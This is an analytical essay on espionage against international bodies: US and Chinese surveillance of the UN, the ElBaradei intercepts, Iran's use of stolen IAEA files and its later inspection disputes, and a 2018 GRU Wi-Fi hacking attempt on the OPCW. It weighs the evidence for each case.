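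Washington also asked its diplomats for technical details of UN computer systems. Common Dreams' *US cables leak sparks global diplomatic crisis* (2010) quotes a request for information on the private networks that top UN officials used, including planned upgrades, passwords and encryption keys. Softpedia's *US Diplomats Asked to Gather Cyber Espionage Intel on UN Officials* adds that Washington wanted to know which versions of virtual private network software (which encrypts a connection across the internet) the officials used, what hacking incidents the UN had suffered, and who ran the office that maintained its computers and communications.

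An official's encryption key is useful to a signals intelligence agency but not to a diplomat. The agency can use a telephone directory to find which lines to tap, and a frequent-flyer number to follow someone's travels. The names of network administrators are useful because their accounts usually give access to everyone else's. From a record of past hacking incidents, the agency could learn which attacks the UN had noticed and infer which it had missed.

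The State Department's spokesman, P. J. Crowley, responded by telling the Guardian that its diplomats "do not engage in intelligence activities". A few days later, Common Dreams (2010) carried a report that the CIA had drawn up the list. Poitras and colleagues recall that the department also said in its defence that it was only helping other agencies. A sentence from the cable, quoted in The Nation's *WikiLeaks Reveals State Department Pushed Diplomats to Spy*, supports this by describing the list as a guide to help all participating agencies plan their collection on the UN.

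These replies do more to explain who wanted the information than to answer the complaint. The cable also asked diplomats to keep reporting biographical details, and the other agencies would have used what they sent. The directive is firm evidence that Washington wanted this information, but only weak evidence that its diplomats supplied it. None of the accounts cites a cable in which an American diplomat supplied a UN official's password, and many diplomats may have ignored the more intrusive items.

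UN officials raised the matter with the US government almost at once. Raw Story's *UN seeks answers from Washington about US spying* (2010), relying on the Guardian, reported that a formal complaint was expected once more details came out. The officials cited the Charter, the Headquarters Agreement and the 1946 Convention, but no legal proceedings followed.

### The intrusion into the UN's video conferences

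Three years later, Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had obtained some of the access the 2009 list was meant to provide. Der Spiegel reported on 25 August 2013 that the agency had broken into the UN's internal video conferencing system in the summer of 2012.

In June 2012 the NSA department responsible for the UN reported "a new access to internal United Nations communication". Technicians from a programme called Blarney also broke the encryption of the UN's video conferencing system. In just under three weeks, the number of decrypted communications rose from 12 to 458.

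Poitras and colleagues and The Irish Times' *US spy agency bugged UN headquarters, Der Spiegel reports* both describe the 458 as decrypted communications, which may not mean 458 separate meetings. A conference that connects several offices might count as several communications, and a dropped connection might count again once restored. The increase matters more than the exact total because it suggests that the NSA could previously decrypt an occasional conference and could now decrypt them routinely.

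The Blarney programme had existed since the 1970s and relied on at least one American telecommunications company, which provided services to the NSA under a US surveillance law. As the UN's host state, the United States could get help from a company that carries communications in and out of New York, whereas a foreign service that wants the UN's traffic has to break into a network or bug a room. Blarney technicians decrypted the video traffic, but the article does not say that the company gave it to the NSA.

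According to the documents, the NSA also kept a team of specialists at the UN who posed as diplomats, and sent a second group from Washington before each session of the General Assembly. If the NSA described its own staff accurately, Crowley's assurance in 2010 that American diplomats were just diplomats was untrue of at least some people with diplomatic status in New York.

Intelligence services targeted delegations as well as the Secretariat. When the European Union's delegation to the UN moved into new offices on Third Avenue in September 2012, the NSA already had the floor plans and had enlarged the parts that showed where the servers were. According to a 2010 overview, the agency had bugged the delegation and copied its hard disks. It had also entered the computer network of the EU's embassy in Washington. An encrypted link joined the two buildings, so removing the NSA's access from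 only one would have achieved very little. The agency reported that it had several times lost access to one building and regained it through the other.

In its April 2013 list of priorities, as Poitras and colleagues describe it, the NSA rated the UN's foreign policy 2 on a scale where 1 is the highest. It rated human rights, war crimes, the environment and raw materials 3 each, and the IAEA 1 for arms control. These ratings contradict President Obama's statement on 9 August 2013 that the agency's only interest was in preventing terrorist attacks.

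These documents are better evidence of spying at the UN than anything a minister or former official has said, because NSA employees wrote them for one another and the White House did not call them false. Its spokeswoman told Der Spiegel that the United States gathered intelligence abroad "just like any other nation". But the reporters who read the documents quoted only short passages, and people tend to overstate their success in internal progress reports.

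### Chinese intelligence on the same network

Chinese intelligence was also spying on the UN, according to an internal NSA report. The report said the NSA discovered the operation in 2011, tapped into it, and copied what the Chinese were collecting. The NSA used this material to produce three reports on prominent current events.

Little is publicly known about the Chinese operation beyond these few sentences, which come from a rival service and do not show which part of the UN the Chinese had entered or for how long. China's interest is not in doubt, but the evidence for the operation comes from a single document.

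The episode also shows why the UN cannot count on a friendly intelligence service to protect it. The NSA knew that China was stealing the UN's information, but nothing in Der Spiegel's account suggests that it warned the UN. With a warning, the UN could have shut the Chinese out, and the NSA would have lost a source. Any member state that discovers a rival inside an international body's network faces the same choice, and its intelligence service will usually prefer to keep quiet.

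### Ban Ki-moon's talking points

The NSA obtained Ban Ki-moon's talking points before Ban, Annan's successor, met Obama at the White House in April 2013. The New York Times reported this in November 2013, drawing on Snowden's files. A weekly internal report had listed it as an operational highlight. The White House would not say whether Obama had seen the talking points.

The United States seems to have gained little, since Ban was going to put these points to Obama in person and the two men agreed on much of what they discussed. The episode suggests that the NSA collected what it could from the UN without considering each time whether the information was worth the risk. In 1999 American officials had at least claimed to have weighed the dangers of hiding antennas in UNSCOM's equipment.

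In February 2016 WikiLeaks published another document, which it described as an NSA summary of a private conversation between Ban and Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, about climate negotiations in 2008. As with Annan's calls, the document does not show which of the two the Americans were monitoring, and they are known to have taken an interest in Merkel's telephone.

### What Washington promised

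The UN's first public reaction to Der Spiegel's report was mild. UN spokesman Farhan Haq said the organisation was aware of the reports and would contact the authorities, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA may have spied on UN. Big deal, or business as usual?*. DW's *UN 'aware' of NSA spying report* (2013) reported that he did not comment directly on whether the spying had happened.

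The answer came at the end of October 2013, when another UN spokesman, Martin Nesirky, said the American authorities had assured the UN that they were not monitoring its communications and would not do so in future. He declined to say whether they had done so before. An American official told Reuters that Obama had recently ordered the NSA to curtail its eavesdropping on the UN's headquarters, which implies that the NSA had been eavesdropping there.

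So the US promise covered the present and the future but not the past. This allowed the United States to avoid admitting that it had breached the treaties, and the UN to avoid having to respond to an admission. The promise was also hard to test, because the UN had no right to inspect the NSA and had given no sign of noticing the 2012 intrusion before Der Spiegel reported it.

The two versions also differ in scope, since Nesirky spoke of the UN's communications in general and the official spoke of the headquarters in New York. Under the official's version, the NSA could still have listened to a travelling UN official, or to a foreign minister who telephoned the Secretary-General.

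### The UN's defences and the leak of 2023

The UN has said little about what it changed in its video system. Its auditors had warned in 2012 that its computer security was weak, and the Secretariat had drawn up a plan to improve it before Der Spiegel's report appeared. The plan did not prevent a serious intrusion in 2019, when hackers entered dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna, including some at the UN's human rights office. They got in because the UN had not installed an available fix for a flaw in Microsoft software. The UN kept the intrusion secret from most of its staff until January 2020, when The New Humanitarian, a news organisation, revealed it using an internal UN report. Some experts suspected a state because of the hackers' skill, but the UN did not identify the hackers.

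In April 2023 a new leak cast doubt on the American assurance. Classified Pentagon documents appeared online after a member of the US Air National Guard shared them in a chat group. Several described private conversations of António Guterres, the Secretary-General since 2017, including exchanges with his deputy, Amina Mohammed. One described him as too accommodating to Russia in his efforts to preserve a deal on Ukrainian grain exports.

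The UN protested more firmly than it had in 2004 or 2013. Its spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said that the UN had formally expressed its concern to the United States and that such surveillance was inconsistent with American obligations under the Charter and the 1946 Convention. As before, the UN took no action beyond protesting.

The documents summarise what Guterres said without explaining how the Americans learned it, so they do not prove that the United States broke its 2013 promise. The source could have been a tap on somebody else or a person in the room. But an exchange between the Secretary-General and his deputy is internal UN business, so a tap on a foreign government's telephone could not account for it. If the Americans intercepted it, they either abandoned the promise that Nesirky had announced or had never understood it as broadly as he did.

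## The nuclear inspectorate between American, Iranian and Israeli intelligence

The UN's secrets are mostly diplomatic, but the IAEA also holds technical ones that could help an enemy attack the states it inspects, such as the design of their nuclear plants and the amount and location of their uranium. The United States and Israel, which accuse Iran of wanting nuclear weapons, have been interested in the IAEA's files on Iran. So has Iran, which wanted to know how much the inspectors had found out.

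### How the IAEA handles secrets

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it goes into weapons. Iran's agreement has been in force since 1974. Article 5 of the agreement requires the IAEA to protect confidential information it learns in Iran and not to pass it to any state, organisation or person. The main exception lets the IAEA give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it, as far as its work requires. The Board consists of 35 member states, and in practice the United States always has a seat, so some of what the inspectors find reaches the US government lawfully.

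A state also has a say in who inspects it. Under Article 9 of Iran's agreement, the IAEA needs Iran's consent to each inspector, and Iran can withdraw that consent at any time. The IAEA must then propose someone else, and its Director General can go to the Board if repeated refusals impede inspections. Iraq had no such right to reject UNSCOM's inspectors.

Iran has used this right against experienced inspectors. In a note to IAEA members, published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it said that it had removed some in response to the conduct of Britain, France and Germany on the Board, and that nobody could expect it to trust inspectors from those countries. It added that 125 inspectors still worked in the IAEA's Iran office, but that number is weak evidence of how many knew the Iranian programme well. The right protects a state against spies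 among the inspectors, but it also lets the state remove the inspectors most likely to notice something wrong, and outsiders can't easily tell which of the two it is doing.

The IAEA's statute asks members to supply any information they think would help it. Inspectors came to rely on such information after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. The IAEA follows the same one-way rule as UNMOVIC, and it has learned to treat what it receives with suspicion. In March 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents the United States had supplied about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

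Secret evidence is also awkward to use against the state it concerns. In 2005 the United States gave the IAEA documents about suspected Iranian weapons work, reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. In 2008 the IAEA told its Board that it did not have permission to give Iran copies of much of this material, which meant that Iran had to answer accusations based on documents it could not properly examine.

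Iran's sharpest complaint concerns Israel, which is a member of the IAEA but has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its 2025 note, Iran argued that the IAEA's case on four old sites rested entirely on claims and forged papers supplied by Israel, a country that was killing Iranian scientists. But the inspectors had also taken samples and found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. Iran did not dispute the particles but attributed them to sabotage, for which it said its security services had recently found new clues. Israel's motives are a good reason to distrust its documents, but they don't explain away the samples, which the IAEA took itself.

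### The ElBaradei intercepts

In late 2004 the Bush administration wanted to stop ElBaradei, an Egyptian diplomat who had led the IAEA since 1997, from serving a third term. He had questioned American intelligence on Iraq and was moving cautiously on Iran. *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004), published in the Washington Post, reported that the administration had dozens of intercepts of his phone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for something to use against him.

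The intercepts of ElBaradei's calls contained no evidence of wrongdoing, three officials who had read them told Linzer. Some people in the administration thought the calls showed bias, because ElBaradei had tried to help Iran through a diplomatic crisis over its nuclear programme. Others saw ordinary telephone diplomacy. One official said that to some readers he sounded "way too soft on the Iranians, but that's about it". The head of an inspectorate has to keep the inspected state talking, so he will sound accommodating to anyone who reads only those calls.

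According to the headline, the Americans had tapped ElBaradei's own phone, but the article describes only intercepts of his calls. As with Annan's calls, the Americans may have been monitoring the people at the other end, in this case Iranian diplomats. The difference matters less here than in Annan's case because, however officials obtained the transcripts, they searched them for grounds to remove ElBaradei.

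The evidence for an operation of this kind is fairly good. Linzer's sources were anonymous, but several had read the transcripts, and they admitted that the search had failed. They may also have wanted to stop the campaign. Linzer reported that John Bolton, an under-secretary of state whose aides said he was eager to see ElBaradei go, disagreed with Colin Powell, the outgoing secretary of state, over how much effort the campaign was worth. The CIA refused to comment, and the NSA said it had no information to provide. The IAEA's spokesman said his organisation had "always assumed that this kind of thing goes on".

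Washington needed a little more than a third of the Board to block ElBaradei, but it had no candidate to replace him. Its first choice, the Australian foreign minister Alexander Downer, would not run against him. It had also considered South Koreans and a Brazilian, whose countries were both under IAEA investigation. American officials hoped to do as they had in 2002, when they forced out José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, before finding a successor. John Wolf, who had shown Blix the unexplained photographs in 2003, had since left the State Department. He told Linzer that campaigns others saw as spiteful had soured the atmosphere even where American concerns were justified.

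The campaign failed in June 2005, when the United States dropped its opposition and the Board gave ElBaradei a third term. He and the IAEA shared the Nobel Peace Prize that October. The disclosure may have helped him, since any government that voted against him would have seemed to approve of the eavesdropping.

### How Iran used the IAEA's files

During the same months, Iran was reading the IAEA's confidential reports. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Iranian military and nuclear officials obtained them between 2004 and 2006. The officials wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. They said they got the reports through "intelligence methods", which could mean a source on the staff, a stolen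 copy or a computer intrusion.

One of the documents concerned a plant near Arak that produced heavy water, which some reactors need and can help a state make plutonium. According to The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers*, the document, sent to Iranian officials in May 2004, set out what the IAEA knew about the site and 18 questions it meant to ask about Iran's nuclear work. Iranian intelligence also warned officials three days in advance to prepare for an inspection there. The usual minimum notice is only 24 hours under the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that widens inspectors' access and that Iran was then applying provisionally.

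States normally have some advance knowledge, because the IAEA sends them written questions and arranges many visits with them. A list of what the inspectors already know is more valuable to them. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who runs a research institute in Washington, explained that Iran could admit what the IAEA knew, volunteer what the agency would soon discover anyway and hide the rest more carefully.

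The uranium mine at Gchine in southern Iran shows how such a deception could work. Albright and Burkhard (2022) reconstruct the case from Iranian documents in *Gchine Coverup Part 3*. The defence ministry had built the mine as part of a secret nuclear weapons programme, and in 2003 Iran began to transfer it to the civilian atomic energy organisation. Officials then needed evidence that the mine had been civilian from the start. They claimed that a company called Kimia Maadan had worked on it for the civilian organisation until June 2003, but the company had ceased to exist in December 2001.

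In about September 2004, a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of the weapons programme, to expect IAEA questions about Gchine and ordered him to produce a "comprehensive scheme". Iran then forged a record that falsely dated the company's dissolution to 8 June 2003. In 2008 the IAEA concluded that the documentation supported Iran's account. It partly reversed that conclusion in 2015 but learned of the forgery only after receiving the Iranian papers in 2018 or 2019.

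If the general based his warning on the stolen reports, this is one of the most damaging penetrations of any inspectorate, because it helped produce a false finding that stood for years. Albright and Burkhard do not show where he got his information. He could have guessed from questions the IAEA had asked openly, and Iran would have needed a cover story for the mine in any case.

Israeli agents took the papers from a Tehran warehouse in January 2018, along with more than 100,000 other documents on Iran's nuclear work. The Wall Street Journal saw them through an intelligence agency from a Middle Eastern country opposed to the Iranian programme. The 2015 nuclear deal had limited that programme in return for relief from sanctions. Talks on reviving the deal were stalled at the time, and Israel opposed a revival. On 31 May 2022, Israel released a set of the documents, and its prime minister,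 Naftali Bennett, accused Iran of stealing from the IAEA (Crisis Group, 2022).

Israel had a motive to choose the most damaging papers, and perhaps to invent some. But a former IAEA official told the newspaper that the IAEA documents were authentic. A forger would have needed access to the IAEA's files to convince someone who had worked there. The IAEA and Iran declined to comment, and the IAEA said nothing publicly for another three years.

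### The IAEA's accusation of May 2025

In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked for a full assessment of Iran's past nuclear work and its cooperation with inspectors. The resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*, dated 31 May 2025, dealt mostly with undeclared nuclear material. In paragraph 60, the IAEA said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents.

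This accusation carries more weight than Bennett's because an inspectorate has little to gain by admitting that it failed to protect its own papers. Every state it inspects will wonder what else has leaked. But the IAEA did not publish the evidence or explain how the documents got out. Albright and Burkhard mention that the agency received the Tehran archive in 2018 or 2019, so its evidence may come from the same documents Israel took and not be independent of them.

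Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who has led the IAEA since December 2019, said at a press conference on 9 June that the matter went back a few years, that documents belonging to the IAEA had clearly been in Iranian hands and that this was "bad". But 2004 was more than "a few years" ago. He may have meant when the IAEA found out, or there may have been a later theft that has not been made public.

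Iran replied on 3 June, in the note that also complained about Israeli intelligence, and dealt with the documents in only one of its 41 numbered paragraphs. It called the IAEA's language slanderous, objected that the agency had offered no proof and demanded that it withdraw the accusation. Iran was right that the IAEA had shown the public no proof. But its reply did little to rebut the charge, because it did not mention the papers Israel had published in 2022, some of which carried Iranian officials' comments.

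### Iran's claim that the IAEA worked for Israel

A week later Iran made the opposite accusation. On 7 June 2025 Iranian media announced that the country's intelligence services had obtained a large archive of secret Israeli documents. Three days later, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, an unnamed Iranian intelligence source told the Fars news agency that the documents showed the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. Fars also claimed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. If true, this would be the worst kind of disclosure by officials and a plain breach of Article 5.

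The documents that Iranian media released on 12 June did not support the allegation of collusion between Israel and the IAEA. Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025) describes what appeared to be a printed letter from 2016, in which Merav Zafary-Odiz, Israel's ambassador to the IAEA, asked Grossi for a meeting. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) dates the letter to 10 May. Grossi was not yet head of the IAEA but Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, where ambassadors routinely ask one another for meetings.

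The other papers were emails about an academic panel at the University of Washington in November 2020. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* quotes one in which Zafary-Odiz said she would be uncomfortable sitting beside an academic who discussed Israel's nuclear programme while she had to ignore it. The published documents that these reports describe include no Iranian letter to the IAEA and no list of scientists.

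The papers may not have been genuine. Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at the Miaan Group, an Iranian human rights organisation, wrote on LinkedIn that they were screenshots without the metadata needed to check them, and that the page numbers were in Persian-Arabic script. Iranian hackers had also broken into academics' email accounts before, so the emails could have come from a university rather than an Israeli archive. Rashidi and the Israeli experts who dismissed the release were unsympathetic to the Iranian government, but anyone can check his points against the images.

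Grossi said that the stolen information seemed to concern Israel's Soreq research centre, though he had seen only press reports and had received nothing official (The New Arab, *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*). His comment makes it more likely that Iran had obtained something from Israel, but has no bearing on whether the IAEA had given Israel anything.

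Iran published more on 24 September 2025, in a television programme presented by its intelligence minister, Esmaeil Khatib. He claimed to have identified 189 Israeli nuclear scientists and officials. The programme also showed photographs of Grossi with his family at Disneyland and at birthday parties, which the ministry said it had obtained from Israeli intelligence. Iran International's *Iran says it obtained secret files on Israel's nuclear program* (2025) reports that the ministry presented the photographs as proof that Israel spied "on everyone", including the head of the IAEA. AFP said in a report carried by Seed Daily that it could not verify the programme's claims.

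In June Iranian media had described Grossi as carrying out Israel's orders, but in September the ministry described him as a target of Israeli spying. An intelligence service may watch its own agents, so both claims could be true. But the photographs, if genuine, are better explained by theft than by collaboration. They would suggest that Israel had got into a private telephone or online account, perhaps a relative's, but they do not show that it had reached the IAEA's files.

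Israel could well have read those files without anyone's help. It has a capable signals intelligence service and is more interested in Iran's nuclear programme than in almost anything else. The NSA had also made the IAEA one of its highest priorities. Iran's suspicion that its letters reached Israel is therefore reasonable, but no published evidence supports its claim that the IAEA handed them over.

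The timing also counts against the claim. It came ten days after the IAEA accused Iran of possessing the agency's documents, and two days before the Board was due to vote on whether Iran had broken its obligations.

### Other ways to learn the scientists' names

Israel could identify the best-known targets without the IAEA. In March 2007 the Security Council put Fakhrizadeh and another scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, on a public sanctions list, with a sentence on each man's work for the defence ministry. Abbasi survived a bomb attack in November 2010. Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush in November 2020. By then Israel also had the Tehran archive, which contained letters addressed to him.

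The archive can't explain the killings of 2010 to 2012, because Israel did not yet have it. Some of the victims were university physicists who published under their own names. Two of them, Masoud Ali-Mohammadi and Majid Shahriari, had been involved in SESAME, an international physics laboratory in Jordan to which both Iran and Israel belong. The theft of the archive and the assassinations suggest that Israel also had informants inside Iran.

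The strongest case Iran has cited is that of Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at the Natanz enrichment plant who was killed by a car bomb in January 2012. An Iranian diplomat later told the Security Council that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors, and suggested that they might have leaked information about him. Inspectors learn the names of the people they deal with, and some could have reported those names to their own governments, as UNSCOM's inspectors did. But many people at Natanz and its suppliers also knew who he was. The timing is a reason to investigate, but Iran has not published any evidence connecting the meeting to the murder.

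An inspector's request can help to single someone out even if nothing leaks. The sanctions list entry for Fakhrizadeh, who was later killed, recorded that the IAEA had asked to interview him and that Iran had refused. The IAEA had reported this to its Board in the ordinary way, and governments then used it to decide whom to sanction.

### The wars and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States soon joined in. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. Iran wrote to Grossi on the first day of the attacks, reminding him that it had repeatedly warned him about Israeli threats to its nuclear sites. The IAEA (2025) circulated the letter.

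Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the president approved the law a week later. Grossi answered that a domestic law could not change Iran's obligations under the treaty. In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a way to resume inspections. Scoop's *Nuclear Watchdog Chief Announces Breakthrough On Iran Monitoring* presented the agreement as covering all of Iran's nuclear installations. But Iran said inspectors would get access only with the approval of the Supreme National Security Council, its top security body, according to an AFP report on Space War, a website about military affairs. Iran declared the agreement void in November 2025, after the UN's old sanctions had come back into force and the Board had passed another critical resolution.

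A second war began on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, which relied on AFP, reports that the war also hit nuclear facilities, but a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, says there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025. Both would be right if the 2026 strikes on these sites were small.

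On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to diplomats in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The referral was for a breach that predated the wars and involved the uranium traces at undeclared sites, though by then the Board was at least as worried about the bombed plants. Russia and China can veto any action in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

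The most pressing question is what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that before the first strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Little further enrichment would bring it to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, and by the IAEA's measure it would then be enough for ten of them. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but has not been able to check, and Iran has not accounted for the rest.

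The IAEA carried out 493 inspections in Iran in 2024, according to figures Iran quoted in its note. In the quarter before the Board met in November 2026, the agency inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. In a report of 13 November, Grossi urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back into the other sites. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

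### Why Iran keeps the inspectors out

Iran blames the attacks for its suspension of cooperation with the IAEA, and the order of events supports this. The IAEA's report of May 2025 acknowledged that Iran was still cooperating on routine inspections, and the suspension came within two weeks of the first bombs. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) lists Iran's stated reasons as the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns about safety, and does not mention leaks. The accusation that the IAEA had given away letters and names was public by 10 June and had not stopped inspections, but the war started too soon afterwards for this to prove much.

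Iran's choice of which sites to open is further evidence that leaks are not its main reason for keeping inspectors out. It has admitted IAEA inspectors to Bushehr, where Russia built the reactor and supplies the fuel and there is little to hide, but not to the places where they could find out how much enriched uranium survived. If Iran believed that the inspectors were Israeli informants, it would have good reason to keep them away from Bushehr too.

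But Iran's suspicion of the IAEA is much older than the wars. In September 2012 Abbasi, who by then ran Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the IAEA's annual conference that terrorists and saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. Inspections went on for another thirteen years, and Iran accepted far more of them under the 2015 deal. Its distrust did not stop it from granting access when it was getting something in return.

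Iran's own interests therefore explain much of its resistance to inspection. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, years before any strikes on this scale, to put pressure on the governments that had abandoned the 2015 deal or, in Iran's view, failed to honour it. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) makes clear that it would do so only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Access to the bombed sites is one of the few things Iran still has to bargain with. Keeping inspectors away from the surviving uranium would also help Iran if it decided to build a weapon.

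Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, has said that safe access to the damaged plants is "materially impossible". The four Western governments reply that Grossi sees no technical reason inspectors could not go in. Najafi's argument is hard to reconcile with the president's offer, since a diplomatic agreement would not clear rubble, though it could remove the danger of another attack.

The fear of what governments will do with inspection results deserves more weight than the leak allegations. In a statement to the IAEA's members in November 2026, Iran said there was no guarantee that information from inspections would not be used for new attacks, because the United States would inevitably learn of it as a member of the Board. It pointed out that the US government was offering up to 20 million dollars for information about the Iranian nuclear programme. The Board is entitled to know what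 the inspectors find, and one of its members is at war with the inspected state, so Iran's argument does not depend on a spy in the IAEA or on anyone breaking Article 5.

The strikes of June 2025 did not require confidential inspection data, because the main enrichment sites had been public knowledge for years and the IAEA had described them repeatedly in its reports. Nobody has shown that such data was used in the targeting. But if Iran has now moved some of its uranium, an inspector who verified it would know where it was, and that knowledge would be very useful to anyone planning another strike.

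On this evidence, Iran's refusal is mostly a response to the strikes and a way to bargain, and the alleged leaks to Israel explain very little of it. Distrust of the IAEA matters mainly because the attacks made it dangerous for Iran to misjudge who sees the agency's results. That distrust is also convenient for Iran, which would have reasons to hide the material even if it trusted the IAEA completely.

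The IAEA might address part of the concern by telling the Board how much uranium it had verified but not where, since Article 5 lets it share only what its work requires. Members who suspect Iran of hiding material would want more detail, and the United States could still use satellites to see where the inspectors went.

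## The Russian operation against the chemical weapons inspectorate in 2018

In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The men left their equipment behind, so there is more physical evidence for this case than for the UNSCOM and IAEA cases.

The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997. Its 193 member states, including Russia, declare their chemical weapons and the relevant parts of their chemical industry, and inspectors check the declarations. By October 2018 they had verified the destruction of more than 96 per cent of the declared weapons, according to the OPCW (2018).

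### Salisbury and Douma

In the spring of 2018 the OPCW was working on two cases that mattered to Russia. On 4 March, Sergei Skripal and his daughter fell ill from a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to identify the poison. OPCW experts took their own samples, and on 12 April the organisation confirmed that Britain had identified the chemical correctly, without saying who had made or used it.

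The other case concerned Syria, Russia's ally. On 7 April an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Western governments accused the Syrian army of using chemical weapons, Russia said the attack had been staged, and the OPCW sent a team to investigate. As a member, Russia would receive the OPCW's reports, but not the inspectors' plans or private correspondence.

### Four men in a hired car

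The Dutch defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, and the head of Dutch military intelligence (the MIVD), Onno Eichelsheim, disclosed the operation at a press conference on 4 October 2018. The Dutch Ministry of Defence published the text as *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*. Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had flown from Moscow to Amsterdam on 10 April with diplomatic passports. A Russian embassy employee met them at the airport. The next day they hired a car, and the MIVD noticed them during its routine monitoring of foreign intelligence services.

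The MIVD worked out within two days that the Russians meant to hack the OPCW from close by. A British partner service helped it, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2018). On 13 April the Russians parked at a hotel next to the OPCW, with the back of their car facing the OPCW's headquarters. The boot held equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic and collecting users' log-in details, with its antenna hidden under a jacket. The MIVD stepped in at 4:45 pm and escorted the men out of the country the same day.

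Bijleveld said the MIVD had prevented the Russians from hacking the OPCW's systems. But the equipment was already running, and neither she nor Eichelsheim said how long it had been on or whether it had captured any passwords.

According to *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (2018), a U.S. Department of Justice indictment made public the same day, the GRU normally hacked its targets from Russia and sent a team only if that failed or did not get it far enough into a network. If it followed that pattern here, the OPCW's defences had probably held up to some extent. The OPCW had noticed more hostile activity on its networks since early 2018, and had told its members and taken countermeasures. Marañon (2020), in *Justice Department Charges Six Russian GRU Officers for Widespread Hacking Efforts*, describes a later indictment that covered Russia's response to the Salisbury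 investigation, including deceptive emails sent to the OPCW in April 2018. The GRU therefore seems to have tried both remote hacking and an on-site team in the same month.

The four men also had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April. One of them, Evgenii Serebriakov, had searched online for a laboratory in Spiez that tested samples for the OPCW, including the Salisbury poison.

The GRU may have wanted to publish the OPCW's files as well as read them. The indictment accuses the same unit of stealing the medical records of nearly 250 athletes from anti-doping agencies in 2016 and 2017, after investigators had exposed Russia's doping programme. Other GRU officers, posing as activists, published selected records, some altered, and offered them to reporters. Altered OPCW documents on Salisbury or Douma would have been just as useful to Moscow, but the indictment does not allege such a plan.

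### The evidence and Russia's denial

The evidence that the men worked for the GRU is very strong. Aleksei Morenets had kept a receipt for a taxi from a street behind a GRU barracks to the Moscow airport. Some of the men's phones had first connected to the mast nearest the same barracks, and Morenets's passport number differed from Serebriakov's by one digit. Photographs on another man's camera showed that they had been scouting the OPCW. The Dutch Ministry of Defence released its material in a 35-page presentation, *GRU close access cyber operation against OPCW* (2018).

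Serebriakov's equipment also linked him to earlier operations. It had connected to a Lausanne hotel's Wi-Fi in September 2016, on the dates when, according to the indictment, he and Morenets hacked the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official staying there. Their colleagues then used the official's password to enter his agency's network in Canada. OPCW inspectors also work from hotels, where neither their headquarters nor the Dutch authorities can protect them.

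Russia denied everything (Associated Press, *West accuses Russian spy agency GRU of widespread cyberattacks*, 2018). It called the case "disinformation" and the wider accusations "spy mania" (The Moscow Times, 2025). A few days later Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said the men had been on a routine trip and had made no secret of it. That does not explain why they had hidden an antenna under a jacket, or took the rubbish from their hotel room and threw it away elsewhere.

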